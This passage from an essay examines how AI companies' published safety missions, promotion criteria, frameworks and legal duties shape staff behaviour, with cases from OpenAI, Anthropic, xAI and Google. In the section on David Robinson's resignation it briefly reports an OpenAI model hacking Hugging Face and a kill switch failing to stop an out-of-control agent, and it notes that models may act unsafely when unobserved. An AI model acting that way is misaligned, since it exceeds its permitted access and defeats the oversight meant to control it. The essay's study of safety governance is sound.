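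Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty made that comparison for large British construction companies in *UK construction safety* (2017). Workers at companies with a zero policy seemed slightly more likely to have a fatal or serious accident than workers at other companies. The numbers were small, and companies with more dangerous projects may be more likely to adopt the policy, so the result is only a warning. But companies can't easily hide a death, so the result is harder to dismiss than a comparison of minor injuries would be.

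Critics worry that zero-accident policies discourage people from reporting accidents. A worker who cuts his hand on day 299 of an accident-free year may say nothing. Zwetsloot distinguishes an ambition from a target to avoid this, but the distinction only works if managers still respect it after the first accident.

A safety mission such as "our models will never cause harm" would have the same weakness, because every failed test would embarrass the company. It is safer to promise to investigate every failed test and to delay a release when necessary, because an engineer who reports bad news then helps the company keep its promise. This promise also makes clear what the company will give up, which a promise of zero harm does not.

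### OpenAI's promotion ladder

OpenAI tried to build its mission into pay decisions. *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* (Karen Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2020) describes a spreadsheet called the "Unified Technical Ladder", which listed what the company expected of staff at each level. Besides engineering and research, it had a column for culture. At level 3, employees were to "understand and internalize" the charter. At level 5, they had to ensure that their own and their teammates' projects were consistent with it. At level 7, they were responsible for upholding and improving the charter, and for holding others to it.

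By Zohar's logic this was sensible. Staff work out what a company values from what it rewards, and they would have concluded from a ladder that mentioned only engineering skill that the charter was optional. The higher levels also describe actions, so a manager can check whether someone raised a conflict between a project and the charter, and what happened next.

Level 3 is more of a problem because a manager can't observe whether an employee has internalised a document, only whether he talks as if he has. In Kelman's terms, a promotion is more likely to produce compliance than endorsement. An employee who wants one has a reason to quote the charter in meetings and keep his doubts to himself. The company then hears more agreement but has less idea what people think. Employees who already believe in the charter have the same incentive, so their sincere agreement also becomes harder to recognise.

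The ladder could have increased real endorsement in other ways. An employee who has to check each project against the charter may come to understand it better and find reasons to agree with it. People who dislike the charter may leave or never apply, which would raise the proportion of believers without persuading anyone. Hao's report doesn't show which of these happened, or how much weight managers gave to the column when setting pay.

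A company that wants to reward service to its mission without giving staff an incentive to profess agreement could reward specific actions, including inconvenient ones. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical people. On a career ladder like OpenAI's, that might mean promoting an engineer who had shown that a popular project conflicted with the charter, or that a clause of the charter was unworkable. Level 7 came close by asking senior staff to improve the charter's text. But junior staff may need the protection more, since they have less to fall back on if a manager dislikes their criticism.

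### OpenAI's mission alignment team

In September 2024, Sam Altman announced that Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2017, would lead a new mission alignment team to promote the company's mission. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company dissolved the team in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

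The decision doesn't prove that the mission had become less important. Seven people could not have explained it to every employee, and they might have had more influence as members of ordinary teams, where colleagues make decisions every day. Zohar and Luria's results give some support to that idea, because workers in their study responded to their own supervisor rather than to the factory as a whole. But moving people to other teams spreads the work only if it remains part of their jobs. If they spend all their time on their new teams' products, the company has stopped doing it.

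OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety teams in July 2026 raises a similar question. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Chen said in a separate statement that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The change could make it harder for researchers to treat safety as somebody else's responsibility. It could also leave one executive to settle conflicts between research and safety in private, where staff can't see how they were resolved.

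The same memo says that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. Chen presented this as a reason for better coordination. But faster releases also leave less time between a failed test and a launch date, so managers would more often have to choose between acting on the failure and keeping the date.

Kroll and colleagues doubt that any single measure could solve such problems, because AI safety depends on how people, incentives and technology work together and needs constant maintenance. They studied what earlier disasters have in common, and the hazards they list include permanent rush, misaligned incentives and symbolic compliance. At Boeing, they write, business pressure led the company to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 aircraft, and fatal crashes followed. A mission team or a promotion criterion may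 help, but only if managers keep making decisions consistent with it.

### The complaint that OpenAI's culture is broken

People who resign from AI companies have complained for years about what the companies prioritise in practice. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned and wrote that safety culture had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Fortune later reported that the team he had helped to lead never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it. If so, staff could measure the gap between the stated and practised priorities by comparing the computing power promised with the amount delivered.

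Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. Mrinank Sharma, the head of its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his resignation letter on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and Tech Brew (2026) reports that he also wrote of constantly feeling pressure to set aside what mattered most. Sharma did not say which decisions he had in mind, and some of his worries went beyond AI. His letter shows that a senior employee felt a gap between values and actions at Anthropic, but not how large it was or whether anyone was at fault.

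David Robinson made a more detailed case against OpenAI in October 2026, when he explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic titled *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. His criticism is unusually significant because he knew what the company's documents required and had helped to describe in public how it met them.

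Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and then strengthening its safeguards. He argued that this had served the company well but that failures were becoming too dangerous, and that "the time for trial and error is over" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he cited a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a more recent one in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an out-of-control AI agent.

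He wanted frontier AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough planning and backup systems that one human error can't cause a disaster. Yet as far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also argued that companies need new science before they build much more capable systems, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model makes safe choices when no one is looking.

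Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that his colleagues are smart, work hard and "try to make good choices". He blamed a culture of extreme confidence, in which people assume they can solve problems as they come up. This resembles the Baker Panel's view of BP, where priorities went wrong without anyone deciding to neglect safety. Stronger endorsement of the mission would therefore not be enough, because a team can sincerely want AGI to benefit everyone and still release a model too early if it is sure it can fix whatever happens.

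In a comment that thezvi reproduces, Achiam called the criticism "substantive" and said it "deserves careful consideration". He agreed with its central point, that AI companies had not adopted enough of the professional safety engineering used in other fields. He wrote that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents with the latest models. He described Robinson as sober and productive, and not someone who had arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga de ejecutivos* (2026) reports that Achiam had announced his departure from OpenAI in July. He was therefore free to speak and was not giving the company's view, but he had led the team responsible for promoting its mission.

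Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee known online as roon replied that it had been a massive success, and argued that if AI had now become too dangerous to develop much further, the company would have learned that from deploying it. Brundage then narrowed his objection. He agreed that developers should learn from real use, but not that they should release products with known flaws when this speeds up sales and teaches them nothing. Staff can use this distinction after a model fails a test, by asking what the company would learn from releasing it on Thursday that it could not learn by waiting.

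thezvi thinks that even the culture Robinson wants would fall short, because careful engineering can't make up for not knowing how to align a superintelligent system. He considers Anthropic's safety culture much stronger, especially among technical staff, but adds that many people there do not share it and some expect to get by through being better organised than their rivals. These are one blogger's impressions from conversations. They do fit Zohar and Luria's finding that climate can vary a lot between teams in one organisation.

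OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that it also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Staff could learn from a pause that safety comes first. Pausing is also compatible with Chen's memo, since a company can hold back a few models while releasing the rest faster.

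Robinson's essay and OpenAI's reply are hard to weigh against each other because he described the culture in general and the company answered with a general practice. OpenAI could make its answer much more convincing by listing the pauses. For each one, staff and outsiders would want to know which test or incident caused it, how long it lasted, whether it moved a set launch date, and what happened to the person who asked for it. A two-day pause in a quiet month would show little, but a six-week delay while a competitor took the lead would be good evidence that OpenAI acts on its stated priority.

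## What publishing a mission adds

A company could keep its mission private, and staff would still have a text to work from. Publishing the mission adds an outside audience. Staff can then hold leaders to it in public, recruits who share the aim can find the company, critics can use the text in court, and the company may gain a good reputation whether or not anyone follows the mission. OpenAI's Charter is the best case to study because twelve former employees tried to use it against the company in a lawsuit in April 2025.

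### A standard to hold leaders to

When a developer publishes its mission, anyone can quote the promises in it. If a promise is confidential, an employee who thinks leaders have broken it can complain to them, but she may lose her job if she shows it to a journalist.

*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, relied heavily on such quotations. OpenAI planned to turn its business, which its nonprofit controlled, into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They quoted the Charter, Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress and a 2019 announcement about how OpenAI would raise money, in which OpenAI stated that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense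 of some or all of their financial stake".

The letter also includes a table comparing six safeguards under the existing and proposed structures. For the Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival, the entry under the proposed structure is "Unknown", since OpenAI had not said whether the new corporation would keep the promise. The signatories could ask about this because the promise was public and specific, whereas a general commitment to safety would have given them nothing to compare.

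In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The letter may have helped, but the attorneys general had legal powers that its signatories lacked, so nobody can say how much difference the quotations made. The signatories with experience inside OpenAI had already left. Current employees can quote the same text, but their pay and promotion depend on the leaders they would be criticising.

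### Recruits who relied on the Charter

The twelve former employees made their case in an amicus brief, which lets people outside a lawsuit offer the court information or arguments. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the former employees' request and that most of them had worked on AI safety or policy.

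According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, a group of former employees who had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024 told a court that the mission had been central to their decision to join. They also said OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people who worried about safety, and that some recruits had turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted that structure.

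Turning down another job is a sacrifice, but OpenAI also offered interesting research and shares that might become valuable. The twelve were trying to show that OpenAI had broken a promise they relied on, which may have affected how they remembered their choice. They are also a small, self-selected group, so their account shows that the Charter attracted some people who cared about safety, but not how many.

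They did not trust the text alone, and argued in the brief that without nonprofit control, OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to helping a rival, because shareholders would want it to race ahead. A company that hopes to attract careful people by publishing a promise to make such a sacrifice may therefore also have to show them who has the power to enforce it.

One of the twelve, Todor Markov, went further in a separate declaration. He had lost trust in Altman because OpenAI made departing staff sign lifetime agreements not to criticise the company. He came to believe that the Charter had been a "smoke screen" that attracted and kept idealistic people without restraining the company. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. That makes his sincerity easier to believe,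 but it doesn't show what OpenAI's leaders intended. They might have meant what the Charter said in 2018 and found it inconvenient later.

OpenAI did not directly address Markov's allegations about Altman. It replied that its nonprofit would remain, its mission would not change, and it was adopting the same legal form as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked.

Whichever account is right, leaders who recruit with a mission may not realize that it attracts the people most likely to notice and object when the company departs from the text.

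### What came of the litigation

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief. She was ruling on legal questions at that stage and found that the brief's factual claims did not help her answer them.

Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). The jury was only advisory (SFist, 2026), but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding and dismissed the claims. The jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission (Michigan Public, 2026). Both men denied doing so. In May 2026 Musk's lead lawyer was preparing an appeal, and a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law was still unresolved.

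The verdict leaves open whether a published mission can bind a company, but it points to a practical difficulty in enforcing one. A company can move away from its mission in small steps over several years, and by the time people who gave its leaders the benefit of the doubt are sure, the deadline may have passed.

Most companies would also face less legal risk from publishing a mission than OpenAI did. *Not for Private Gain* bases its legal argument on the purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, and uses the Charter as evidence of what that purpose means. A nonprofit's directors have a duty to pursue its purpose, and attorneys general can enforce that duty. The letter argues that in a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they have a financial reason to want more profit. Employees could not enforce the mission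 in either case. The agreements that OpenAI described in 2019 required staff to accept a financial loss for the Charter's sake, but that requirement did not give them a right to sue if the company ignored the Charter.

### Publication as show

Markov's complaint resembles decoupling, the gap between policy and practice that Zohar and Polachek tried to narrow. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many organisations have similar departments, plans and policies, even when these do little for the work, because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Meeting this expectation helps organisations attract money, staff and public trust. But the official policies often get in the way of the work, so managers keep the two apart and avoid inspecting the work too closely. Decoupling does not require anyone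 to lie, since people can sincerely believe in a policy and assume that someone else is carrying it out.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, or routinely breaks it. In means-ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy faithfully, but it does little for its intended purpose. Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling to become more common as outsiders demanded more proof of compliance, because organisations would then do what they had promised even where nobody knew whether it worked.

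xAI, now SpaceXAI, provides a possible example of policy-practice decoupling. In its safety framework, it promised to share the results of its safety tests, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite this as a case of a company not following through on a commitment. They also note that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded limits in the framework's draft version, and that the final version, published that August, no longer contained those limits. The framework was still a draft when Grok 4 came out, so xAI could argue that it had not yet fully committed itself. One missing document also does not establish a routine.

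There is no well-documented example of means-ends decoupling at an AI company. Proving it would require evidence that staff followed a policy and that the danger stayed the same, but the severe accidents these policies are meant to prevent are too rare to show whether the danger has changed. The conditions for decoupling exist, however. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Anthropic could therefore honestly pass every review without the reviewers knowing whether its safeguards were good enough.

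Staff can tell when nobody carries out a policy, because they know whether they ran the test. Means-ends decoupling, where staff carry out a policy that doesn't serve its goal, is harder for them to see. Carla, the engineer who endorses her company's mission, could run every required test carefully for years without learning that the tests measure the wrong thing.

### Scores for twelve published frameworks

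Stelling and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of what AI companies have published about managing severe risks. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

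Three of the criteria concern culture. For leadership, the researchers looked for a clear statement that the company is strongly committed to managing the risks of its models. For risk culture, they looked for a commitment to build such a culture or for practices that contribute to it, such as training and safety drills. For speaking up, they looked for whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to encourage employees to report violations.

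| Company | Leadership statement | Risk culture | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% |
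| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. NVIDIA did best because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk. Anthropic scored 50% for mandatory security training, which is useful but is only part of a safety culture. No company scored above 50% for its leadership statement. xAI scored 50% partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security" and for warning that people could misuse advanced AI.

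A low score means that a company's framework doesn't tell the public how the company maintains a safety culture. That matters to a recruit comparing employers and to an employee who wants to quote a commitment. It doesn't show that staff are careless or afraid to speak. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company that sets out its whistleblowing policy elsewhere could still score 0%. They acknowledge that they may underrate companies with good habits and brief documents.

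A high score is just as limited. xAI came second only to Anthropic on the three criteria together, yet The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports one former employee saying that many people there had become disillusioned by its lack of safety standards, and another saying that there was "zero safety whatsoever". Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that a former engineer, Devin Kim, is suing xAI, claiming that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. xAI had published the final version of its framework, which promises to protect whistleblowers, in August 2025. These accusations come from former employees, two of them anonymous, and a court has yet to test Kim's, but unlike the scores, they come from inside the company.

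There are other reasons for caution. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. And a company could raise its culture scores considerably by copying its competitors' best passages, without changing how its staff work.

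### What the law now asks for

European and Californian law have made some of these documents less voluntary. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and its rules have applied to new models since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice published in July 2025, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can also comply in other ways. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing the rules, for example by requesting information or ordering a recall. The Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

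That chapter includes a measure on promoting a "healthy risk culture" (European Commission, 2025). Its examples, according to ASIS International, include leaders who set the right tone, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for staff to assess risks without bias, and reporting channels that people use and managers respond to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that companies should let staff challenge decisions and regularly remind them of the whistleblower policy. The chapter also mentions anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

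This is closer to what research on safety climate recommends than anything in most of the twelve frameworks. But the items are examples of a healthy culture, not a checklist every company must complete. Some are also much easier for regulators to verify than others. A company can easily prove that it emailed the whistleblower policy to everyone, but it is harder to prove that a junior engineer would dare to use it. If regulators accept the email as sufficient, the measure could itself produce means-ends decoupling. Signatories also send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which helps regulators but does not by itself give staff or recruits a text to quote.

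California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though they add that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Fines give a company a reason to do what it has published, but also a reason to publish less. A company can more easily violate "we will pause" than "we may consider pausing", and most of the twelve frameworks already use wording like the latter for important decisions.

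The California law also protects whistleblowers whose job involves handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally, update them monthly on the status of their reports, and pass those reports on to officers and directors at least quarterly. Employees in unrelated roles, such as sales, are not covered, although other California laws protect employees more generally when they report illegal conduct.

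Neither the EU nor California requires a company to publish a safety mission, which could leave an engineer with less legal protection if she reports a violation of one. In California, if she reasonably believes that a release violates her company's published framework, she can report it to the attorney general as a breach of the law. If the release violates only the mission, California law protects her report only if she also has reasonable cause to believe that the release puts the public in serious danger.

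## Commitments that a few leaders can change

Leaders who no longer want to keep a published promise can break it, which may bring a fine, a lawsuit or at least bad press. They can also rewrite it, which is usually legal but leaves staff working under a version they never agreed to.

An employee who endorses a mission may be endorsing its wording, the purpose behind the wording, or the authority of the people who interpret it. These are easy to confuse until somebody changes one of them. Suppose an AI company promises not to release a model until it has passed every required safety test. The purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, and a safety committee decides which tests to require. Three possible changes would look very different to three employees:

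| What leaders change | Someone who endorsed the wording | Someone who endorsed the purpose | Someone who trusted the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company will now wait only if its main competitors wait too | Has lost the promise she agreed to | Has to judge whether waiting alone would prevent any harm | Accepts the change if the committee supports it |
| The company takes hacking tests off the required list | May not notice, since the sentence is the same | Objects if those tests were catching real dangers | Accepts the change if the committee chose it |
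| The head of sales takes over the committee's decisions | Sees no change | Worries about how the company will apply the rule | Has lost the people he trusted |

Comparing the old and new texts of a mission would reveal only changes to its wording. A company could let staff vote on every word and still change what the mission means by redefining a term or replacing the people who apply it.

The employee who endorsed the purpose comes closest to internalisation in Kelman's sense. She can accept a new text that serves the same values better, but she needs an argument for it, not just the board's approval. If leaders can rewrite the mission on their own, its wording shows only what they intend for now. She can endorse the purpose, and the rule for changing the wording, for longer than the wording itself.

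### OpenAI's principles of April 2026

Altman published OpenAI's five principles under his own name on 26 April 2026. They omit the Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival and its statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which Euronews (2026) quoted when comparing the two texts.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, along with OpenAI's assurance that it would guide the company throughout AGI's development. Altman's post does not mention the Charter, so staff had two sets of principles and no explanation of which applied where they differed. One more sentence in the post could have clarified whether Altman meant to add to the Charter or replace it. If he meant to add to it, the promise to assist a rival still stands. If he meant to replace it, an engineer who joined because of that promise has lost it without being told.

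Altman's general reason for changing principles is that AI is too unpredictable for fixed positions. He recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about letting others download GPT-2, an early language model, and says the worry was misplaced. He promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's operating principles change. But he gives no reason for leaving out this particular promise, and doesn't mention consulting staff or a board decision. How staff felt about the new text is not publicly known. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that the principle of adaptability explicitly reserves the right to change course, and that the principles also justify some of OpenAI's unusual business decisions, such as buying huge amounts of computing power.

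### The missing word in OpenAI's tax filing

Most American charities describe their mission in a public tax form they file each year. In its forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its form for 2024, filed in late 2025, the mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". A scholar of nonprofits, writing for The Conversation in February 2026, took the change as an explicit signal that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety.

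The missing word alone is weak evidence for that. The new wording is essentially the sentence that opens the Charter's account of the mission, so OpenAI may have just made its documents match. But in the Charter, OpenAI also promises to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and the new statement doesn't include that promise.

The other deletion may matter more, because by calling itself unconstrained by the need for a financial return, OpenAI had told its staff that financial returns would come second. It dropped the phrase around the time it became a more conventional business with shareholders, when the phrase would have been hard to defend. The article does not identify who chose the new wording, and it includes no explanation from OpenAI or sign that staff had a say. According to the article, the change went largely unreported outside specialised outlets, so many employees may not have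 noticed it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a safety framework rather than a mission, but it contained the company's most specific promise about what it would give up. In the May 2025 version, the company called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

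The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In return, it promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a safety "roadmap", whose contents it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the company did not lower any of the safeguards already in place.

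Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and described it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, but according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, he was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He mentions a fair amount of internal discussion about whether the roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the old promise. For each roadmap goal, his team also asked whose help it would need and whether those people thought it achievable. The team did consult people about the goals, but he does not describe a staff vote or a formal comment period on dropping the promise.

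Anthropic gave much fuller reasons than OpenAI. It argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also explained that its tests had been less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high. It added that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models would need. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state-backed hackers was "currently not possible".

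Many of the angriest reactions came from people outside Anthropic who said its staff had told them something different. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Odysseus was tied to keep him from giving in to the Sirens. Another wrote that people had relied on the promise when choosing their careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

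The old text was less strict than those employees apparently believed. Williams and Freund report that a footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. If the critics remember correctly, some staff had endorsed a stricter promise than the company had made. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

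### Google's AI Principles

Google's 2018 AI principles, which followed a staff protest, had a section titled "AI applications we will not pursue" that covered weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened human rights. Google removed the section on 4 February 2025. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, compares the two versions. The new one replaces the promise not to build certain things with a promise of due diligence to align Google's work with "user goals, social responsibility", international law and human rights. The Center called the new reference to human rights almost meaningless.

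*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that when journalists asked why Google had changed its principles, a spokesperson sent them a company blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (AFP, 2025) notes that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. None of these reports names the person who made the decision or describes a consultation with staff. According to DevX, several employees expressed concern afterwards.

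For staff who endorsed the purpose of the old text, Google's reason is harder to accept than Anthropic's. Anthropic argued that its promise had stopped serving its purpose, and someone who shares that purpose can check the argument. Google appealed to a different aim, which an employee who had protested in 2018 might not share. It did not argue that its ban had failed to keep the company out of weapons work. The protesters had helped to get the ban written, but that gave them no right to a say when Google removed it.

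### The case for leadership control

AI changes quickly, so it helps that a company's leaders can change a policy quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were mostly chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions since February, and a staff ballot on each would be excessive. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the February rewrite for about a year, which would have left plenty of time for a two-week comment period.

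Leaders are also legally responsible for the result. OpenAI's directors, for example, must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, so they could fail in that duty by following a staff vote they believed was dangerous. But as with the original drafting, the board can hear staff first and still make the final decision.

Leaders may know things they can't safely tell thousands of people, such as that a competitor is close to a dangerous capability or that their own security has a weakness. But Anthropic's practice suggests that companies can share more than this implies. It promises to give its full risk reports to all staff with regular security clearance, and its full roadmap to every full-time employee. It also admits that it will often lack the information about competitors that its new conditions depend on, so its leaders will sometimes have to guess too.

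A text that many people can edit may contradict itself. Karnofsky recalls that some people thought Anthropic's security standard was supposed to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model, while others thought it was less demanding. Someone had to settle the question, and in May 2025 Anthropic specified that the standard did not cover theft by such employees. But the confusion arose under a policy that leaders controlled, and OpenAI's two sets of principles show that a company can produce an unclear position without staff involvement.

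The argument about promises that no longer work is more convincing. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain danger levels could have forced the company to pause, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. A promise can be worse than none if it gives people a reason to underestimate a danger. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the revision but came to think that honesty about a company's limits is better than a commitment it won't keep. This shows that the promise had to change, but not that leaders should have changed it alone, since the staff who assessed the risks could have described the pressure firsthand.

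Leaders can also use their freedom to do more than they promised. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could catch up. The company had dropped its commitment to pause only nine months earlier. In October, thezvi had concluded from its prospectus that it would admit outside evaluators regardless, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause in AI development, but describes several voluntary steps that he hopes to "formalize over time". Until he does, Anthropic's leaders remain free to end the pause.

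### The case against it

One of the LessWrong critics argued that nobody has committed to pausing under a certain condition if they can change the commitment when the condition arrives. Karnofsky replied that such commitments work by making failure embarrassing. To meet its own standard, Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This took cooperation from teams with different managers and priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something like the policy.

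A promise that leaders can revoke may still change what staff do, but it probably works best while staff expect it to last. An engineer who thinks the company will soon drop a requirement has less reason to work on meeting it.

Leaders also have a financial interest in dropping expensive promises. Another critic pointed to the fortunes Anthropic's leaders stood to make from its share sale. But ordinary employees often own shares too, and many of OpenAI's staff had money at stake when they backed Altman's return in 2023. Giving staff a vote would add points of view without removing the conflict of interest. A company can only remove it by involving somebody whose income doesn't depend on the decision.

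People who took a job because of a commitment have a further complaint when leaders change it, since they can't get back the offers they turned down. Anthropic can answer that it always called its policy a living document, which is a fair answer to anyone who read the policy closely but a poor one to a recruit whose future colleagues described it as binding. A company could avoid much of this by telling applicants which commitments its leaders can change without asking anyone.

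Finally, staff learn from the pattern of revisions, just as Zohar's factory workers learned from their supervisors' decisions. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had once completed a round of tests three days late, and that its next policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. This is plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the delay. But as with a manager who loosens a test limit before a launch, staff can't learn much from one case. Some of Anthropic's later changes made its policy stricter. In April 2026, for instance, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews of its risk reports.

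### Checks that already exist

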